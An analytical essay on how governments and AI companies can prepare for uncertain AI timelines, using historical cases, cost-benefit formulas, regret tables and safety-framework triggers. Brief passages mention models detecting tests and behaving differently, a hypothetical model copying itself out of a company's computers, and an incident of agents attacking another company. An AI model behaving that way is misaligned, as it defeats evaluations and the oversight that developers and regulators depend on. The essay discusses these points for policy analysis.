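Independent audits of AI systems would serve both concerns, and Sætra and Danaher name them as a possible area of agreement. A law could give outside auditors access to a company's models and internal records, and require the company to report what they find. The auditors could then check whether a model marks down job applicants from a particular group, and whether it helps with cyberattacks or behaves differently when it appears to be under test. Both camps need the same legal powers and many of the same skilled staff, though they would still have to decide how the auditors divide their time.

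Present harms and future risks compete for attention when a developer has to choose between remedies that each address only one of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data. Suppose a company has one team for a year. If the team cleans the data, the next model may treat loan applicants more fairly, but this would probably do little to stop a much more capable system from deceiving its developers. If the team instead works on detecting deception, the applicants may gain nothing. A company that can't or won't hire a second team has to decide which harm to leave for later.

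## What goes wrong when institutions plan for speculative futures?

In the 2000s, nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, prompted the same complaint about wasted attention. Enthusiasts predicted it would lead to enhanced minds and even immortality, and ethicists began to debate who should have a right to them. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that these debates treated a merely possible future as fact.

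### How "if" becomes "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann noticed a pattern in arguments about speculative technologies. A writer describes what would follow if a technology existed, then drops the "if" and treats the consequence as demanding attention now. It is fair to say, for example, that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Without the "if", this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality soon is already complicit in murder, though nobody has shown that the research is likely to succeed.

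Nordmann thought this was a waste of ethical concern, which he considered a scarce resource. He didn't object to all preparation. With global warming, he wrote, governments and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it down, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

One of Nordmann's examples was a forecast in the notes from a workshop on brain-computer interfaces. According to the notes, paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. The notes suggested that at this rate patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that the trend led there, because controlling a device by concentrating is very different from transmitting a thought. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78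 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's date was too early, but its forecast was closer to the truth than Nordmann's criticism suggested. He may still be right about transmitting thoughts, since the implants pick up attempts to speak.

Nordmann also criticised Nick Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to study its consequences, and called the prospect "incredible". He was right that being unable to rule something out isn't evidence that it will happen. But Bostrom had only asked people to consider the possibility, which seems modest now that most forecasters have underestimated AI.

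The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008, calling speculation a red herring. She argued that ethicists should choose subjects according to how much good their thinking can do, not whether the subjects are current or likely. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, she argued, preparing for even a very unlikely outcome is worthwhile if it would be bad enough. And if ethicists waited until a technology was certain, scientists would have to develop it without their guidance.

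Roache deliberately set aside Nordmann's complaint that speculation makes remote events look more likely than they are, so the two positions are compatible. A danger with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening can deserve preparation, but a committee that comes to see it as certain will spend far too much on it.

In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson judges speculation by its purpose. A philosopher may use a far-fetched case to test a moral principle meant to hold everywhere, though someone has to justify that assumption. Unrealistic cases are harder to defend in applied ethics, where they can divert attention from urgent issues. Evidence that speculation about AI has done this is mixed, but the distinction is useful for officials because a story about superintelligence can be a good test of a theory and still be a bad basis for a budget.

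### Acting before the evidence is in

Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

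The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes from month to month, while evidence about its effects takes much longer to collect. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

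Collingridge mainly worried that a technology would become hard to change. Bengio and colleagues add that an ineffective rule can also become entrenched, so acting early doesn't guarantee later governments more freedom.

Waiting does not reliably bring good evidence about AI either. Developers keep much of the information about their training data and internal tests private. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. Some faults barely show up in tests. In one study that Bengio and colleagues discuss, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were about the same as those of more reliable models.

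The chance to act can also end abruptly. A country may take decades to become dependent on cars, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, even the next day.

### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

The inquiry into Britain's response to COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its main plan, written in 2011, was for influenza. The planners assumed nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so they prepared to cope with its effects and gave little thought to containing it. When a different virus arrived, the government had to improvise mass testing and lockdowns.

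AI rules with thresholds based on the computing power used in training could go wrong in a similar way. Lawmakers chose that measure when developers improved models mostly by training them with more computing power. Developers can now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make the thresholds less effective, because a model below the threshold could be more capable than one above it.

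Preparation for one danger sometimes helps with another, though. American agencies have been moving to new encryption since around 2016 because a large quantum computer could break many of the methods in use (The Information, *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*). On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the move immediately, partly because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some current encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting data to decrypt once the AI methods mature (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade*).

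The flu plan relied on an assumption about how flu spreads. By contrast, to change its encryption, an agency has to find where it uses the old methods and learn how to replace them, and this work is useful whatever breaks those methods. The new methods might also have weaknesses, so *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to switch methods as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single one.

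### Early rules that outlast their reasons

A 1986 US law on the privacy of electronic messages let investigators obtain an email without a full search warrant once a company had stored it for more than 180 days. This made some sense at the time, because storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their messages, so an email left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Within 20 years people were keeping their whole correspondence online. In 2016, after a court ruling had limited what investigators could do under the rule, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill.

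Even a unanimous vote in one chamber wasn't enough to remove the rule. An early mistake in AI law could last in the same way, because a law stays in force if the legislature does nothing. Companies also hire staff and design products to comply with a rule, and those that have already paid to do so may prefer to keep it if it makes it harder for new companies to compete.

### Lost credibility after false alarms

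Suppose an agency issues a warning whenever it thinks the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent, and its estimates are perfect. Nine out of ten warnings will still be followed by no disaster. The public sees only those nine warnings, and may reasonably start to question the agency's judgement.

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu strain that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. No pandemic came, and the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials suspended the programme in December, and the head of the Center for Disease Control soon lost his job. Preparing may still have been right given the evidence from Fort Dix, but the government could have stockpiled the vaccine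 and waited to use it until the virus spread.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. Many researchers ridiculed the decision. Nine months later the company released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented. OpenAI had identified a real kind of danger several years too early, and people who remember the episode only as hype have a reason to discount the next warning.

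### Emergency powers for a few

An institution that expects a catastrophe may want to act faster than normal procedures allow. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after a preview limited to "trusted partners". *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for that limit so that the model's capabilities could be assessed first. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do in cyberattacks.

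These measures were fairly mild, since they concerned abilities that officials could test and GPT-5.6 reached the public soon afterwards. But while such a limit lasts, somebody has to choose which partners get access, and those partners can use a powerful model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software while everyone else waits. People without access also can't check whether the danger is real. Longer restrictions would give the government and a few companies a growing advantage, and more reason to keep it.

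It is also hard to say when an emergency about the future is over, because a danger that hasn't arrived may always be a year away. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. The law had no end date and was still in force more than 20 years later, by which time presidents had used it against groups that did not exist in 2001.

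### Does preparing too little cost more than preparing too much?

Supporters of early action accept that it can fail but argue that inaction would usually be worse. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a common argument for planning around near-term AGI. If advanced AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators might have to improvise. If it arrived much later, governments would have prepared too soon, but the loss might be small by comparison.

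A simple formula shows what this argument needs. Early action pays if

*p × q × L > C,*

where *p* is the chance of the harmful event, *q* the chance that the measure works, *L* the loss it would avoid and *C* its cost. Suppose the loss is 20 times the cost, so that *L* is 20 and *C* is 1. If the measure is certain to work, it pays when the event has a probability above 5 per cent. If the measure has only a 20 per cent chance of working, the event has to be more than 25 per cent likely.

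The money could also do good elsewhere. If spending it on a present problem would bring a benefit of 3, early action must bring a benefit of more than 3, not just more than 1. This is a numerical example of Nordmann's point about scarce concern.

| Chance that the measure works | Lowest *p* at which it beats doing nothing | Lowest *p* at which it beats the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% | 15% |
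| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% | never |

The argument is therefore weaker if nobody knows whether the measure would work. A rule aimed at the wrong danger has a low *q*, as does a warning that people ignore because of earlier false alarms. Lock-in raises the cost. A rule that costs 1 a year and takes ten years to repeal costs 10 in total, so even a perfect measure is justified only if *p* is above 50 per cent. Emergency powers can also create a new risk. A 2 per cent chance of a separate loss of 20 adds 0.4 to the cost, which raises the threshold for a perfect measure from 5 to 7 per cent.

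People who apply the formula to AI also need to use *p* for the chance of the catastrophe in question, not the chance that AGI arrives. If someone gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe if it does, *p* is 5 per cent.

Measures that require little effort or sacrifice pass the test easily. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a conflict over Taiwan, for which defence planners prepare options without first agreeing how likely it is. Such plans take little effort to write. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That was a sensible precaution even though nobody knew the probability. An international halt to AI development would require far greater sacrifices, so its supporters need much better evidence that the danger is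 likely and that the halt would hold.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that the harms of being unprepared are vivid and easy to blame on someone. The harms of excessive caution are often harder to see, because a patient who dies never learns that a drug would have saved them if it had come a year earlier. An official who wants to avoid blame may therefore spend too much preparing for disasters that would make the news.

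### When the loss has no limit

The formula stops being useful if *L* has no upper limit, because then any measure that might prevent the loss is worth any finite cost, however small *p* is.

In 2008 philosophers argued about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start work. A few people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, Nicholas Shackel accepted that this was very unlikely but denied that anybody had the right to risk destroying all present and future goodness.

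This reasoning can support opposite actions. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the collider destroys humanity, and an equal chance that it leads to a discovery that saves humanity from something else. If both losses are infinite, the formula justifies both switching the machine on and keeping it off, whatever the other consequences. The same problem arises with AI, since somebody can always imagine a superintelligence that prevents a catastrophe as well as one that causes it.

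Physicists had reassuring evidence about the Large Hadron Collider. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. But Toby Ord pointed out that most risk estimates rely on known physics, which such an experiment is meant to test. Anders Sandberg's *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008) calls this point simple but important, and adds that the right kind of estimate is unclear.

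In *My adventures in demonology*, Sandberg describes a paper he later worked on about this problem. When a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can matter far more than the result. Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is badly wrong. If the chance of disaster in that case is one in ten thousand, the overall risk is about one in ten million, or 100 times the published figure.

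This makes a remote danger harder to dismiss, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending. People who can't tell one in ten million from one in a billion have no reliable probability to multiply by an enormous loss. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) thinks that people who cite possible unknown dangers as a reason to close colliders do science a disservice. Unknown dangers might follow from almost any decision, including a decision to close a collider.

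Some defenders of early action would give up multiplication in such cases. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) argues in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that standard risk assessment works badly for experiments at the edge of knowledge, and that scientists can protect an experiment from challenge by how they frame the question. He thinks judges can and must still evaluate the risk, using qualitative reasoning. For example, a judge who can't check the physics could ask whether the people who estimated the risk stood to gain from the experiment.

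Others would ignore any danger for which there is no credible evidence. Roache objected that this rules out some unlikely but very severe dangers that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would consider. Neither side has a precise threshold for deciding which dangers to ignore.

Much of the argument about AI can be made with finite losses. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent can make their case without assuming that the loss would be infinite. Their opponents can then dispute the percentage or ask how likely the proposed measure is to work. This is more useful than arguing about infinity, because evidence can change the answer.

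### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese officials and researchers presented a plan for a new kind of computer. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry expected computers of the 1990s to spend most of their time reasoning with stored knowledge, and it wanted Japan to lead. The Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and was to last ten years. Its researchers aimed for machines that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as typical computers of the time. They hoped such machines would understand speech and translate between languages.

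By 1992 the Japanese government had spent more than $400 million. The researchers had built parallel computers with speeds roughly at the bottom of the target range, and many young engineers had gained experience. But the machines couldn't hold a conversation or translate reliably, and Japan's computer companies had little use for them. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The project committed early to logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from facts and rules, and to special hardware for running it. Its researchers later changed their programming language but kept the basic approach. Meanwhile, ordinary computers became faster and cheaper every year. The planners were right that people would want machines that could talk and translate, but those machines eventually came from a different approach, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, using chips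 originally designed for video games. In terms of the formula, the planners had a reasonable forecast and a *q* close to zero.

The decision may still have been reasonable in 1981. IBM alone was spending several billion dollars a year on research and development by the end of the decade, so $400 million over ten years was a fairly small bet on leading a very large industry. It would have been a better bet if the ministry had divided the money between several approaches.

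Fear of Japanese competition helped computing programmes in Britain and the United States win money. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's book *The Fifth Generation* warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme that year. The US Defense Department's research agency spent about $1 billion over the next decade on Strategic Computing, whose goals included a self-driving vehicle. Japan never took the lead that people had feared. Some of the money still paid for useful computing research, but the broader promise of thinking machines lost credibility. After several such disappointments, some researchers avoided calling their work artificial intelligence.

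### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that these gases caused the hole.

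The negotiators began with partial cuts and required regular reviews of the science. They also agreed that if they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could tighten the cuts for everyone, without each country ratifying the change. The table shows what developed countries agreed to do about CFCs.

| Year of agreement | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
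| 1985 (an earlier treaty) | cooperate on research, with no cuts |
| 1987 | halve consumption by 1998 |
| 1990 | end it by 2000, with a few exceptions |
| 1992 | end it by 1996, with a few exceptions |

Developing countries had longer to make the change, and from 1990 a fund supported by richer countries helped them pay for it. The fund has since approved roughly $4 billion. Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. In their 2022 assessment, scientists working for the United Nations expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

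The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the original cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the cuts were worth making if *p × q* was above about 0.6 per cent, so governments didn't need to be sure of the science.

The countries that phased out CFCs still made a mistake they later had to correct. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the countries agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons too, by more than 80 per cent over about 30 years.

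The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an agreement on AI would probably lack. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling substitutes. Cheating was also detectable because scientists measure the gases in the air, whereas nobody has a comparable instrument for dangerous AI capabilities. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

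## How can a plan hold up when the date is unknown?

The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol started with modest cuts and agreed in advance how to tighten them. Planners have formal methods for working this way under deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely each possible future is. Forecasts of AGI are a clear case of such uncertainty. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, using the same model, gave ranges that ended in 2030, 2050 and 2070.

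### Scenarios, stress tests and pathways

In scenario planning, a group writes several different stories about the future and tests its plans against each. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s, after its planners had described a sharp rise in oil prices shortly before one happened. A group using the method first names the decision it has to make, such as whether to fund a national centre for testing AI. It lists the forces that could affect the result, picks out those that are both important and uncertain, and combines them into a few consistent stories. Then it asks how each option would turn out in each story and changes the options that fail badly. Finally, it notes the early signs that would show which story was coming true.

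*Advanced AI Possible Futures* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five such scenarios, ranging from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improvement. In the plateau scenario, models in 2026 still make basic reasoning mistakes and a shortage of data limits progress. That was plausible in July 2025, but 2026 turned out very differently. A planner who used the scenarios can now give this one less weight, though a plateau could still begin later.

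A handful of stories covers only a few of the possible combinations, and a vivid one can seem likelier than it is. Robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND, uses a computer to check far more of them:

1. The planners agree on the candidate strategies, on what counts as success and on the quantities they are unsure of, such as the date of AGI or the time it takes to build safeguards.
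2. They run every strategy through a model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of values each time.
3. They look for the conditions under which each strategy fails.
4. They change the strategies to remove the weaknesses, and run the model again.
5. They compare the strategies that remain and decide which trade-offs to accept.

Robust decision making might show that a strategy fails if AGI arrives before 2031 and safeguards take more than three years to build. People can agree on that finding even if they disagree about whether AGI will arrive before 2031. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts this approach with the usual practice of predicting first and acting afterwards. If people can't agree on a prediction, nothing happens, and if they do agree, the plan fails when the future turns out differently. Robust decision making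 still needs a model of how AI affects the world, and it can't test futures that nobody thought to include.

Adaptive pathways is a method for deciding what to do first and when to change. Planners list the measures they could take and estimate under what conditions each would stop being good enough. They map the possible routes from one measure to the next and begin with a measure that leaves good routes open. They then choose something to monitor and set a trigger that leaves enough time to prepare the next measure. Britain's Environment Agency planned London's flood defences this way in 2012. It monitors sea level and other indicators, and if the water rises faster than expected, it can bring forward its decision about upgrading or replacing the Thames Barrier.

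AI capability is harder to measure than sea level and changes faster, so a plan for AI depends much more on whether its triggers work.

### A regret table

In an invented example, a government can wait until AGI looks close, pass strict rules for developers now, or build the capacity to test models and bring in rules when a test result crosses a set threshold. The table gives the total loss from each choice, including the damage AI does and the cost of the policy.

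| Loss if AGI arrives in | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Strict rules now | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Testing capacity with triggers | 55 | 25 | 10 |

Regret is the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice for the date AGI actually arrives. If AGI arrives in 2028, the best choice is strict rules, with a loss of 40. A government that waited has a loss of 100, so its regret is 100 − 40 = 60.

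| Regret if AGI arrives in | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 60 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| Strict rules now | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Testing capacity with triggers | 15 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Testing is the safest choice by this measure, because its largest regret is only 15. The government can reach this conclusion without assigning a probability to any date.

The trigger could fail in 2028, perhaps because the threshold was too high or the developer didn't report what its model could do. The rules would then come in too late, and the loss would be 95 instead of 55. Testing would have a largest regret of 55, compared with 40 for strict rules, so strict rules would be the better choice. This holds whenever the loss from testing in 2028 is above 80.

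A government willing to assign probabilities to the arrival dates can get a more detailed answer. If 2035 and 2050 are equally likely, strict rules have an expected loss of 40 whatever the chance of arrival in 2028. Testing with a working trigger does better unless the chance of 2028 is above 60 per cent. If the trigger is certain to fail in 2028, that threshold drops to 29 per cent. For a government that puts the chance of 2028 at 40 per cent, testing therefore has the lower expected loss if the trigger works, and strict rules do if it is certain to fail.

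The regret method also has an odd flaw, which is that whoever decides which options to compare can influence the answer. Suppose an adviser adds an immediate halt to the table, with losses of 10, 60 and 90. Its largest regret is 85, so it isn't a serious contender. But it cuts the lowest possible loss for 2028 from 40 to 10, which raises the largest regret from testing to 45, even with a working trigger. The largest regret from strict rules stays at 40, so strict rules now rank ahead of testing, though neither policy has changed.

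### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues divide AI policies by how much their value depends on when advanced AI arrives. A robust policy does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best policy for any of them. Their examples of robust policies for governments are building technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came from a different technical approach from today's.

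A timeline-contingent policy makes sense only if advanced AI arrives within a certain period. Aggressive near-term safety requirements are based on the expectation that it will come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs on the expectation that it won't. Sarma and colleagues don't reject such policies, but want officials to state the assumption behind each one and review it as evidence comes in. In the invented table, testing is robust only while its trigger works.

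Sarma and colleagues also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security rules should respond to the dangerous abilities that models show in tests, before the models go on sale. Officials therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. Officials should also ask whether a new ability would make a difference in practice, since an attacker may face other obstacles. For these policies, Sarma and colleagues would plan for the shorter plausible timelines.

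A government can wait for observed effects, such as lost jobs, falling wages or rising productivity, before it pays for labour measures like retraining, rather than acting on benchmark scores. But it may need years to pass the laws and set up the systems for better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, so it has to start on those before the losses appear. If AI automated a large share of office work at once, there might be few new jobs to retrain people for. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

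*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, applies similar reasoning to AI that does AI research. Each measure has to be cheap, or clearly useful, even if such research never becomes dangerous. It also must not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. One measure is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for evaluating AI.

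Low-cost measures can still take a long time to put in place, however. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready on the shortest timelines, and they advise governments to prioritize those that can be carried out quickly.

### Triggers inside AI companies

The leading AI companies already have triggers in their safety frameworks, the published policies for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's framework has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's has High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind's has Critical Capability Levels. The company tests a new model for a specified ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards or, if it can't, hold the model back. Mengesha credits the frameworks with firm commitments of this kind, named decision-makers and clear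 documentation rules. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research is a simpler trigger because it doesn't depend on a test of danger.

Mengesha's main criticism is that each framework covers one company and treats each type of hazard separately. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a laboratory that handles viruses. A model might copy itself out of a company's computers but be unable to improve itself, leaving nobody sure how serious the escape was. In these cases, cloud providers, regulators and rival developers would have to work out a joint response for the first time during a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that an incident at one AI company can quickly affect another.

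In other fields, organisations have settled some of this beforehand. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, a country must notify the World Health Organization of a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

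Companies have reason to resist such plans, because clear triggers take away their freedom to decide case by case and they would pay for preparations that mostly benefit others. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to government contracts, and making companies put up a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The bond would have to be large, because if holding back a model costs a company $1 billion, it is unlikely to do so to avoid losing $100 million.

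The registry could also help when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players contribute too little to prevent a disaster when its threshold is uncertain, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player becoming less confident that the others will act. Published plans could restore some of that confidence, but only if the players believed them.

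### What governments could watch

Sarma and colleagues suggest five areas to monitor. Each bears on a question that forecasters disagree about.

| Area | What to watch | The disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Scores on problems unlike the training data | Whether current methods can produce general reasoning |
| AI research | Share of research tasks that AI automates | Whether AI will greatly speed up its own development |
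| Economic use | Productivity and depth of adoption | How far economic effects lag behind capability |
| Computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether models still improve with it | Whether further scaling will pay off |
| Security | Official tests of hacking, biological and autonomous abilities | When knowledge turns into practical ability |

They give two examples of events that should make planners rethink long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying a fixed response to such events in advance. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks designed to last for years, without dramatically changing policy. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

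Mengesha puts more faith in commitments made beforehand. The better choice probably depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A government can safely make small, reversible steps automatic, such as extra tests or a report to officials. It has more reason to hold a review before it stops a company's research. Fist and colleagues propose an intermediate response. If a company's automated research crossed a risk threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work, defences against AI-driven disruption, or wider use of the AI it already has. CAISI would set the thresholds beforehand, with advice from companies and outside evaluators.

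### Late signals, interested parties and moving thresholds

A trigger has to go off well before the danger, and how long before depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the danger begins when AI agents reach a time horizon of 800 hours, meaning they can complete tasks that take people that long, and a government needs a year to prepare its response. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the government has to start preparing at about 240 hours. If it doubles every four months, the government has to start at 100 hours. A government that chose 240 hours would have only seven months' warning if progress sped up to a doubling every four months. It would also need new tests, because METR's tasks could hardly measure a horizon beyond 12 hours.

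Indicators can stop being useful quickly. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which frontier models were still well below expert level. By September models had almost mastered it, so officials could learn little from it about further progress.

A signal may also never reach the people who need it. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, companies may keep their most capable models internal for months, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative. In the invented example, not receiving the signal raises the loss from 55 to 95.

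The companies do much of the measuring, and they have an interest in the result. In 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, where it could outscore the version Meta had released. Sarma and colleagues also cite research showing that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report. A company wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark, but it has a reason to want a low one on a test of dangerous abilities, since a high score may delay the product. It can get a low score without dishonesty, for instance by giving its testers too little time to find out what the model can do.

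Companies also have room to choose their definitions. Anthropic reports the share of its model research and development that Claude leads. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, meaning AI development that AI itself accelerates. A government can't tell from either report how close the industry is to automating half of AI research. Officials who adopted that threshold would first have to define "automated", or each company could use the definition that suited it.

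Companies can also change the threshold or the response. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Mengesha notes a similar provision at Anthropic and regards it as transparent but still a loosening of commitments. In May 2025, days before releasing the first model subject to its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so it no longer covered some employees with access to the model's weights.

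Some changes are sensible, because companies knew less about the models when they wrote the first frameworks. But others can't base their plans on a commitment that a company can weaken just before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol's members also changed their targets, but no manufacturer could relax its own limit. An AI company could come closer to that arrangement by having an outside body approve any weakening of its framework.

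### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

If warnings are unreliable, one response is to depend on them less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They want governments to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their main strategy is resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

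Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of measures as "no regret", meaning that they would help whatever happens with AI. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds the knowledge and skills that later measures will need, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third consists of direct defences, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open models and competition between developers, but concede that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

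They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect enforcement to become steadily more intrusive. Nonproliferation also leaves society dependent on a single barrier. If somebody steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, there may be little else to limit the damage.

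The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about the economy but not about safety. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens those who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

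Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the history of computer security. Software that finds vulnerabilities faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders made it one of their main tools. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at fixing them. For a time, though, teenagers could bring down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition this time too. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

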